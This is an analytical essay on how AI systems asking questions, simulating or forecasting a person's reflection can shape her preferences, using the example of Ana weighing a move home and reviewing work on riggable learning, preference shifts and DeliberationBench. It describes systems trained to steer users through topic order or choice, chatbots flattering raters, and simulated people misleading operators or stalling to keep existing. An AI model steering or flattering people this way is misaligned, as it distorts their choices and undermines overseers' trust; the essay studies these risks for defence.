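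Errors can also build up over a long reflection, because each answer affects the next question. As a rough illustration, suppose a twin has a 72% chance of matching Ana at each of ten steps, and its errors are independent. It would match her at all ten only about 4% of the time. If Ana herself had an 82% chance of repeating each answer on another occasion, she would repeat all ten about 14% of the time. These differences would not matter if the different sequences of answers led to the same endpoint, but the operator would be relying on the twin to show whether they do.

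The most extensive recent evidence on simulated deliberation comes from groups. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents considered topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The agents used 11 configurations of models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. A survey asked them to rate considerations and rank policies, as 407 members of the assemblies had done. In two thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the topic for two rounds. In the rest, they only answered the survey twice, which showed how much their answers changed without discussion.

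Flechtner measures whether deliberation makes people's preferences fit their reasons better. For each pair of participants i and j, let ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations, and ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) the correlation between their rankings of the policies. If two people agree closely about the considerations, they should also rank the policies similarly. The Deliberative Reason Index averages the gap between the two correlations over all pairs:

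DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Two people can rank the policies in opposite orders and still get a perfect score on the index if they disagree just as much about the considerations. The table gives the results for people and for AI agents whose instructions described good deliberation. Diversity is the average distance between two participants' survey answers.

| | People | AI agents |
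|---|---|---|
| Diversity before deliberation | 18.78 | 6.51 |
| Diversity after deliberation | 17.57 | 6.77 |
| Gain in the index | 0.099 | 0.029 |

The people began with very different views and became more alike, while the agents began with similar views and moved slightly apart. The agents' gain in the index was less than a third of the people's and was not statistically robust. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their scores fell on some ethically contested topics, including a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Ana's question is more like the contested topics.

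The agents' discussions still scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of how well participants justified their views and engaged with one another, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a separate deliberative poll. An operator who read a thoughtful transcript from the simulated Ana could therefore wrongly conclude that she had reflected as the real Ana would.

The agents had no instructions to represent different people, which could explain why their views were so similar. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot of 60 deliberations in which each agent had a persona based on a cluster of real participants' values. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. In the assemblies on the same topics, deliberation had increased agreement about policies by 0.104 and about considerations by 0.077. Among the agents with personas, agreement about considerations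 rose by 0.066, but agreement about policies hardly changed. The pilot therefore did not reproduce the change in preferences, which is what a sealed simulation is meant to predict.

The pilot covered only three topics and two models, and a persona based on a cluster contains much less information than a twin based on hundreds of one person's answers. Newer models may also do better, although larger and more recent models were not clearly better in a separate study that Flechtner describes. In that study, Kreia Umbelino and Veri compared 54 language models with 526 assembly participants. People scored higher on average, but most individual models performed about as well as people did.

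Group results can't show how well a twin would predict one person's change of mind, and there is little evidence on that. For now, an operator would have little reason to trust a simulated endpoint on a decision like Ana's, however well the twin reproduced her existing opinions.

### A simulated person's interests

Better models would bring other difficulties. Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that an idealized person might conclude she is probably in a simulation and then behave differently. The simulated Ana could become suspicious if she had a month with no work, no bills and unlimited accurate information. She would then be deciding what to tell the people running the simulation, which is not the decision the real Ana faces.

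The operator could try to hide the truth from her, but an admissible policy may not include lying. Some idealizations also rule out staying silent. Railton's A+, for instance, is all-knowing, so he would have to know that he was simulated.

Wei Dai has raised the related worry that idealized people might favour themselves over the people they are supposed to advise. If the simulation ends when Ana reaches a stable decision, and she wants to go on existing, she has a reason to stay undecided. She might also refuse an unpleasant but informative experience, such as a simulated winter of caring for her father at night, because she would be the one to go through it.

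Railton's theory partly addresses this by asking what A+ would want for A. But a simulated person can answer that question and still care more about herself. The operator would need some reason to think she was answering honestly.

Christiano later hoped to consult only simulated people who could not tell whether they were simulated, and to ask them mainly about their own futures. For Ana, this might mean simulating an ordinary month, with her manager's emails and her father's phone calls. She would have less reason to suspect that she was simulated, but she would also have fewer of the conditions that are supposed to make reflection better than ordinary life.

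### Moral status

A model accurate enough to reflect as Ana does might also suffer as she does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI system could do to conscious beings within its own computations. One of his examples is a system that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them once it has learned enough.

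If that is possible, checking for path dependence could itself be a moral problem. An operator who simulated every order of ten considerations in detail might create millions of people who worry about their father and then cease to exist. Running fewer orders would weaken the check on selection, and using a simpler model would increase the risk of misrepresentation.

In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed looking for a test that could identify some computations as definitely not people, so that an AI system could restrict itself to those. Nobody has such a test for models detailed enough to predict years of reflection. A digital twin built from survey answers is much less worrying, because it doesn't copy Ana's brain. People disagree about whether language models have experiences, but that question also arises for other uses of them.

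### Reporting the result

At some point, the system may tell Ana what it found, and from then on it can disturb her. She might defer to the forecast, resent it, or take it as permission to do what she already wanted.

Suppose Ana has a 0.3 chance of endorsing the move if she hears no forecast. If the system tells her that the chance is r, it becomes

f(r) = 0.2 + 0.5r

The simulation is accurate, so the system reports 0.3. But hearing this raises her chance to 0.35, so the forecast is no longer correct. If the system then reports 0.35, her chance rises to 0.375. Further corrections move the forecast toward 0.4, the only value that is still correct after she hears it, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

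A forecast of 0.4 is accurate if Ana hears it but wrong if she doesn't. To leave her chance at 0.3, the system would have to report 0.2, which is false whether or not she hears it. So under this rule, no forecast she hears can be correct and leave her chance unchanged.

Social scientists studied the same problem long before anyone proposed simulating a person's reflection. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), Herbert Simon considered a pollster whose published forecast affects the vote because some people join the winning side and others rally to the losing one. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered public forecasts more generally, including forecasts of prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). Both papers showed that a correct public forecast can exist if people's reactions to it are continuous, meaning that a tiny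 change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. Many people had thought such forecasts would inevitably defeat themselves.

The argument is simple when the forecast is a single probability, r. Since f(r) always lies between 0 and 1, it can't be below r when r is 0, or above r when r is 1. If f is continuous, it must equal r for some r from 0 to 1. To find that point, the forecaster has to know how people will react to a forecast as well as what they would have done without one.

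This result is less reassuring for someone trying to discover Ana's reflective preferences than for a pollster, who only needs the forecast to match the vote. A forecast can come true by changing her.

There may also be more than one self-confirming forecast. If Ana trusted the system more, her chance of endorsing the move might instead be 3r² − 2r³. Reporting 0, 0.5 or 1 would then make her chance match the report. The system could tell Ana that she would certainly endorse the move, or that she certainly would not, and be right either way. Accuracy would therefore be no reason to choose one of these two forecasts over the other. If the system chose one because of the decision it wanted Ana to reach, it would be steering her.

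If Ana's reaction to the forecast isn't continuous, there may be no self-confirming forecast. Suppose she hates being predictable, so her chance of endorsing the move is 0.1 if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and 0.9 if it is lower. Then every forecast is wrong. This resembles Yudkowsky's muddle, in which someone rejects a banana when he gets one but complains when he doesn't.

The system could give Ana its reasons with the forecast or instead of it. She could then judge the reasons herself, which is better than deferring to a number. But the system would choose which arguments she heard, much like a debate assistant that argues only one side. A vague report, such as "you could go either way", might influence her less but would also be less useful.

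The remaining option is to act on the result without telling Ana. She would have no forecast to react to, but she would have to live with the consequences and would have no chance to object. Yudkowsky thinks a friend in everyday life should not extrapolate someone's wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree. He also rejects a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous and then grants it after Fred tells it to stop arguing and follow orders.

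Finding out whether Ana would readily agree normally requires explaining the result to her, which could change her mind. The system could simulate the explanation and her response instead, but the simulation would rely on the same model that produced the result.

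## Reducing and testing the influence

Whether a system questions Ana, argues in front of her or simulates her, it has to choose which considerations to include, in what order, and when to stop. Developers can't avoid this, but they can remove some of the reasons a system might have for choosing in its own favour, and they can check how much the result depends on those choices.

### Rewards for steering

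Suppose a developer trains a system to maximise Ana's satisfaction a year after her decision. The system is better at advancing her career than at finding help for her father, so it can deliver a satisfaction of 0.9 if she stays and 0.6 if she moves. If duty and career are her only considerations, she stays when the system raises career first and moves when it raises duty first. Raising career first therefore earns 0.9, while picking the order at random earns 0.75 on average:

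0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Training would tend to produce a system that brings up career first. This steers Ana even if nobody told the system to keep her where she is and everything it tells her is true. She may well be happy with the outcome, but the report that on reflection she would want to stay depends on which of the two lives the system is better at improving.

The developer could instead score the system on whether Ana endorses its report. That would reward the system for leading her to whichever endpoint she is most likely to endorse once she reaches it, and people can come to endorse many different things.

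### Learning processes that an agent cannot rig

The child who picked a career by picking which parent to ask had the same kind of incentive. Armstrong and colleagues analyse such cases as faults in a learning process, which is the rule that turns an agent's history into a conclusion about what it should aim for. If h is everything the agent has done and observed, the process gives each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h). The process is unriggable if the following sum, taken over all histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy π:

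Σ P(h | π) · P(R | h) · R

The sum is the reward function the agent should expect to end up with. Ana's system ends up with the goal of helping her stay if it raises career first, and of helping her move if it raises duty first. The sum depends on the policy, so the system can rig the process.

An agent may even accept a guaranteed loss to rig the result. In one variant of the career example, asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point available from medicine. Yet asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

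They also trained agents in a small simulated grid, where an agent could collect money worth 10 points to a banker or a stethoscope worth 1 point to a doctor. It could first visit a parent to learn which career was correct. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor", and the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers, so going straight for the money earned 4.9 points by that goal, but −0.1 by the doctor's. Similarly, a system could learn not to mention Ana's sister if her answer would probably lead to a less rewarding goal.

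An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, with the goal that its own colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

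The stronger condition, that a process is uninfluenceable, requires the goal to depend only on facts that the agent's actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into one that meets this condition. Designers choose a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever goal the process would have produced under that policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope over the next hour can write its own. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it can still write a note, but the note doesn't affect its goal.

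In the simulations, the default policy was to go straight to the mother, so the correct career was the one she would name. This removed the incentive to choose whom to ask based on the answer they would give, but it also meant that the designers had decided whose answer counted. Similarly, the system would aim to help Ana move if the default were solitary writing, and to help her stay if the default were the friend's questions. It couldn't change either goal through its choice of questions. But the reference policy, which earlier affected only the measured influence on Ana, would now determine what the system tries to achieve. The system would also need an accurate model of Ana to estimate the result of a conversation that never took place.

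Armstrong and colleagues concede another drawback. If people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Ana might reasonably want to change the procedure halfway through, for example if she realises that nobody asked about her sister.

### Eight ways to count changing preferences

A developer might hope to avoid unwanted influence by choosing more carefully whose satisfaction to maximise. Carroll and colleagues examined this with a model in which both the person and the world change. At each step, the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how she judges things. The system's action a can change both. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, so the same event can be good by Ana's standards in March and bad by her standards in June. To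 train the system, a developer has to decide which θ to use when evaluating each event.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand, he would rate becoming one at −100. Afterwards, he rates each further dose of conspiracy content at +100. A system that maximises Bob's rating at each moment incurs the initial loss, breaks even at the second step and is ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing θ, and each one either allowed this kind of influence or was too cautious to be very useful.

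| Rule | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards changing her wants to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores any objections she had before the change |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Can lock in her early wants, and may still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Can't improve on that course, and may still change her |
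| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step at a time | Allows quick influence and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Requires a value judgement, and may still change her |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

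Carroll and colleagues say that final reward is close to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate a reply after it has affected them. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering people. Final reward is also the rule most like asking Ana at the end of a session whether it went well.

Reflective preferences are a form of privileged reward, and Carroll and colleagues list coherent extrapolated volition as an example. They warn that pursuing one set of preferences can change the person into someone who doesn't have them. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and no longer want it. So even if a system correctly concluded that Ana, on reflection, would want to move, helping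 her move might change her into someone who wished she hadn't.

Shortening the period over which a system maximises reward can remove some of these incentives. If Bob's system maximised reward just one step ahead, turning him into a conspiracy theorist would only lose it 100 points. But a longer period gives a system more incentive to avoid clickbait, which attracts people now and makes them trust the recommendations less later. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer periods. A reflection partner that maximised Ana's approval of its next reply would have little incentive to lead her to a particular decision, but a strong incentive to agree with her.

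ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow helpful influence without deciding which preferences are right. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_inaction) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from θ. Among the policies that pass, the rule selects one that no other passing policy beats for one θ without being worse for another. This would probably allow a system to correct Ana's mistake about the price of a carer, since an Ana who wanted to move and an Ana who wanted to stay could both use the right figure. But if inaction leaves her in her current city, a policy that led her to move would be worse than inaction for the Ana who wants to stay, so the rule would exclude it even though her father needs care now.

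Carroll and colleagues also show that the formal model alone may not settle whether an influence is legitimate. The same numbers used for Bob could describe a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love music, an influence that seems welcome. They also assume that the person's possible preferences, and the way each action changes them, are already known. A real system would have to find these out, partly by asking. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends who are changing without a general theory of how to do it.

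In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how preferences change instead of choosing one set to satisfy. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers could help a developer describe how a session had affected Ana. The thought of her father's fall might make her want to go home this weekend without changing her view of what a daughter owes a parent, and measuring the two separately would show that only the first had changed. Kanwal and Tran also point out that many institutions shape preferences deliberately, as when schools teach fairness or health campaigns discourage smoking, so a general rule against influence would be too broad.

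Kanwal and Tran's standard is that preferences should develop in a way that is coherent, well informed, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The last condition brings back the observer problem, since they also argue that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences.

### Separating deliberation from competition

A system trained without any reward for steering might still belong to a company that profits if Ana stays. Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* considers such pressures on whole societies. Deliberation here means working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Christiano worries that competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first,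 and that AI will speed this up.

People could agree to stop competing until they have finished thinking, but Christiano thinks that would be hard to achieve. He would prefer to separate deliberation from competition. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each let a trustworthy AI system earn money and provide protection for them while they took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted, and then direct their systems accordingly. If the systems were competent enough, the competition would have very little effect on what Alice and Bob decided.

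In a modest version for Ana, one system would help her reflect and another would carry out her decision. The first would not be rewarded for her later satisfaction, so the 0.15 points available for bringing up career first would no longer affect its training. Its operator would also need to have no financial interest in her choice, and might have to turn down money from employers and care companies.

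Christiano doubts that deliberation can be completely separated from competition, because persuasion is part of both. Alice and Bob need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but each can use the conversation to mislead the other. If they deliberate apart, they are safer from manipulation but learn less. If Alice isn't sure what she wants, the system competing on her behalf may also have to ask her, and its questions then become part of her deliberation.

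Competition can also act as a check on people's reasoning. Christiano finds it a little frightening to remove that check, since a community with terrible habits of reasoning could keep its resources indefinitely. In the discussion of the essay, the pessimistic position is that nearly everyone would go wrong without competition, and the reply is that there is little evidence for widespread and permanent decline. Similarly, a person who reflects while shielded from rent, deadlines and her father's opinions might reach a conclusion that she would abandon within a week of ordinary life.

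### Selection by a system with no stake

Ana's system would affect the result even if it gained nothing from her decision. If it raised topics in alphabetical order, career would come before duty, and she would stay, just as she does with the system trained to maximise her satisfaction.

Such cases needn't be artificial. The career agent in the four-day trial had no instructions to favour any career, but it praised people more when they committed to a plan. Removing the incentive to steer is still worthwhile, because an incentive can make a system search for whatever order, wording or omission works best on each person. A system with only an arbitrary habit is less likely to find what works best, but the habit will affect every user in the same way until someone notices.

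### Trying different orders

One way to detect the influence is to vary the procedure and see whether the result changes. Suppose Ana has three considerations: duty (+0.4), her career (−0.4) and the possibility of paying for a carer (−0.3). Any consideration that opposes her current leaning counts for half its weight. The table shows how her leaning changes in each of the six possible orders of these considerations.

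| Order | After the first | After the second | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty, career, paid care | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Duty, paid care, career | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Career, duty, paid care | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Career, paid care, duty | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Paid care, duty, career | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Paid care, career, duty | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.50 |

She moves in two orders and stays in four, so voting favours staying. Averaging does too, since the average endpoint is about −0.32. This looks like a fairly clear answer, and no system could have produced it by choosing a convenient order.

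But a system could have produced that result through its choice of considerations. Without paid care, one order ends in moving and the other in staying, and the average is 0. If the system instead raised her father's loneliness as the third consideration, and that counted +0.3, four orders would end at +0.5 and two at −0.05. Ana would then seem to favour moving. If it raised both paid care and loneliness, the 24 possible orders would again split evenly. All of these considerations are relevant, and averaging over orders doesn't determine which ones to include.

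It doesn't fully remove the reward for steering either. Suppose the developer forces the satisfaction-maximising system to use random orders but lets it choose the third topic. If it raises paid care, Ana stays two thirds of the time:

(4/6) × 0.9 + (2/6) × 0.6 = 0.8

If the system brings up her father's loneliness, she stays one third of the time, and the system scores 0.7. Training would therefore favour paid care. The developer has reduced the reward for steering, but the system can still steer her through its choice of topics.

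The spread of the results is more informative than the average. If two admissible policies lead to different endpoints from the same starting state, Ana's endpoint depends on the policy. Even if twenty policies agree, another might give a different answer. An operator who reported "she moves if duty comes first and stays otherwise" would give Ana something she could think about, whereas an average of −0.32 would leave out the reason for the disagreement.

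### Reversed orders and delayed retests

An operator can reset a simulated Ana and try all six orders, but the real Ana remembers each trial, and it can affect how she responds to the next. Suppose a system raises duty and then career, and she ends at +0.2. The next day it reverses the order, and each consideration affects her by the same rule as before. Career now opposes her existing leaning, so it takes her only to 0, and duty then takes her to +0.4.

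If the original session had begun with career, she would have ended at −0.2. The reversed session would have taken her to 0 and then to −0.4, so she would have stayed both times. In either case, her answers agree because the first session influenced the second, so the reversal fails to expose the effect of order as intended.

Waiting before the retest could help. If Ana's leaning had returned to 0 by then, the reversed order would have produced the opposite decision. But nobody knows how long that would take. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of AI persuasion had gone when they contacted people five to ten months later. Ana's father may not be able to wait that long. Her circumstances could also change, so a different answer might result from those changes rather than from the questions.

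A simpler retest would be to ask Ana a few weeks later whether she still agrees with her decision, without going through the considerations again. If she doesn't, and nothing else has changed, the original session probably had a temporary effect on her. If she does, the session may have helped her understand what she wanted or changed her in a lasting way, and the retest alone can't show which.

Developers can avoid the memory problem by randomly assigning many users to different orders, as survey researchers do. The results wouldn't settle Ana's case, but developers might learn from them which topics need the most care.

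### Different questioners and questions from the person

Using several questioners could reduce the risk of missing something. Suppose each has a 30% chance of failing to mention Ana's sister. If five questioners' omissions are independent, the chance that all five leave her out is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five run on the same model and have the same habits, the chance could be close to 30%. An operator who saw only that the five agreed couldn't tell whether the questioners were independent.

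Five separate interviews would also disturb Ana more than a single interview would, and the last system would question her after the other four had already influenced her. It might be better for each system to write a list of considerations without seeing the others' lists or speaking to her. The operator could then combine the lists and remove duplicates before anyone questioned her. This would keep any single system from controlling the agenda, although someone would still have to decide whether "guilt" and "duty" were the same item.

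Ana could also choose the questions by writing down what mattered to her and deciding where to begin before the system suggested anything. The reasons on her list would come from her, and she would notice if the system left one out. Other things would still influence her. If her father had phoned that morning, she might well start with him. She wouldn't think to question the price of a carer if she believed she already knew it.

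So the system would probably have to add something. It could wait until Ana had finished her own list, then mark its additions in the record. Suppose she starts with duty, goes on to her career and reaches +0.2. The system then mentions paid care, which takes her to +0.05. The record would show that most of her remaining leaning disappeared after the system's suggestion, and she could decide whether the suggestion deserved that much weight. But asking for her leaning just before making the suggestion might increase the suggestion's effect, as halfway ratings seemed to do in the study of Polish lawyers.

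None of these variations reveals a mistake that every run shares. The simulation that left out Ana's halving habit gave the same answer in all six orders, and more runs would not have exposed the omission. If a model leaves out her sister in every order, it may also miss that omission when it checks the transcripts. At least some of the checks therefore need to rely on people, or on records of what people did that the system under test had no part in producing.

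### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides a check of this kind for political opinions. It compares how people change their minds after talking to an AI system with how other people changed theirs in deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then repeat the survey. The result is something like an estimate of a population's reflective preferences.

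Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total. Some concerned taxes, benefits, voting and energy, and the rest concerned how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the others chatted with it about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

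The AI conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on proposals about American policy and 1.30 points on those about chatbots. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations, an association that was statistically significant for both American policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01).

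Among people who had talked about travel, there was no significant association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the resemblance came from discussing the topic, not from talking to a chatbot or thinking about the issue alone. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so a weak association would have been harder to detect. The discussion group's p-values also show only that the resemblance is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is close.

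### Agreement on average and disagreement in spread

The AI conversations increased the spread of opinion, whereas the polls had reduced it. On the American policy proposals, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations, compared with a fall of 0.13 after the polls. On the chatbot proposals, the AI conversations increased it by 0.10. The polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

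An average can hide a difference like this. Suppose ten people all rate a proposal at 5. If each moves to 6, the average rises by 1 and they still agree. If five move to 8 and five move to 4, the average also rises by 1, but the group is now divided. A benchmark that compared only averages would treat the two processes as the same.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, whereas the people in a deliberative poll had to talk to others who disagreed with them. They didn't test this explanation. It's also uncertain whether AI conversations themselves increase the spread, because the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). It's perhaps more worrying that the conversations didn't bring the parties closer together, since the polls did so on the same questions.

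The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions. They differed significantly on only one topic, targets for American emissions, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Participants nevertheless rated the conversations quite differently. They found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. People's ratings of a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how it influenced them.

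Hewitt and colleagues think the similarity may ease fears that particular models have peculiar effects on people's views. But it also gives a reason to doubt that models from different companies can serve as independent questioners. If six models move people in much the same direction, their agreement about Ana might come from something they share, such as overlapping training data, rather than from Ana. The result doesn't prove this, because six good advisers would also have similar effects.

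### The choices behind the yardstick

A deliberative poll is a questioning policy too. Organizers choose the proposals and experts, and someone writes the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose this information from a "view from nowhere". Organizers also decide who or what moderates the small groups, and a moderator can influence a discussion by encouraging one person to continue or moving on to the next proposal. DeliberationBench compares the average endpoint of an AI conversation with that of a reference policy, the deliberative poll, which is π0 in the notation used for Ana.

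It is a better reference policy than most. Its organizers aim for balance and publish their procedures, and they have no obvious reason to want people to favour, say, ranked-choice voting. Participants also hear from people whose remarks the organizers didn't script. But someone who distrusts the briefing materials has no more reason to trust an AI system that moves people in the same direction.

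Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the comparison assumes people in another random sample would have changed their minds in roughly the same way. Organizers could test this by running two polls on the same proposals. If separate teams also prepared the materials and trained the moderators for each poll, the difference between the results would show how much they depend on who prepares the poll. If an AI system's results differed from one poll's by less than the two polls' results differed from each other, there would be little cause for concern.

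The benchmark has other limits. All the participants were American, and the idea that good influence looks like open debate among equals comes from a particular liberal tradition. Polls also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much. An AI system might even do better than a poll, for instance by giving people accurate information that the briefing materials lacked, but that improvement would lower its score on the benchmark.

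For these reasons, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They consider a correlation near zero or below it a warning, but they don't consider a perfect correlation the goal. A model could move people in the "right" direction with bad arguments or by presenting only one side. Training on the benchmark would make this more likely, because it would reward a model for steering people to the poll's result by any means that worked.

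They also plan to use simulated users to test new models cheaply, and to run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. They intend to check the simulations against existing experimental data first. This check is essential because digital twins have so far captured little of the variation between people, and variation is where the AI conversations and the polls differed. If the simulated users were too alike, a model that divided real people could pass the simulated test, and nobody would run the experiment with people.

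No deliberative poll has covered whether Ana should move home, and a national average wouldn't show what she wants, but a developer could adapt the method to decisions like hers. The developer could recruit volunteers who were deciding how to care for a parent, and randomly assign some to an AI system and others to small groups with people who had already faced the choice. If the AI system's users were much more likely than those in the groups to stay where they were, the developer would have reason to examine which questions the system asked and which it left out. The difference wouldn't show that the groups were right, since people who have moved home may want others to do the same.
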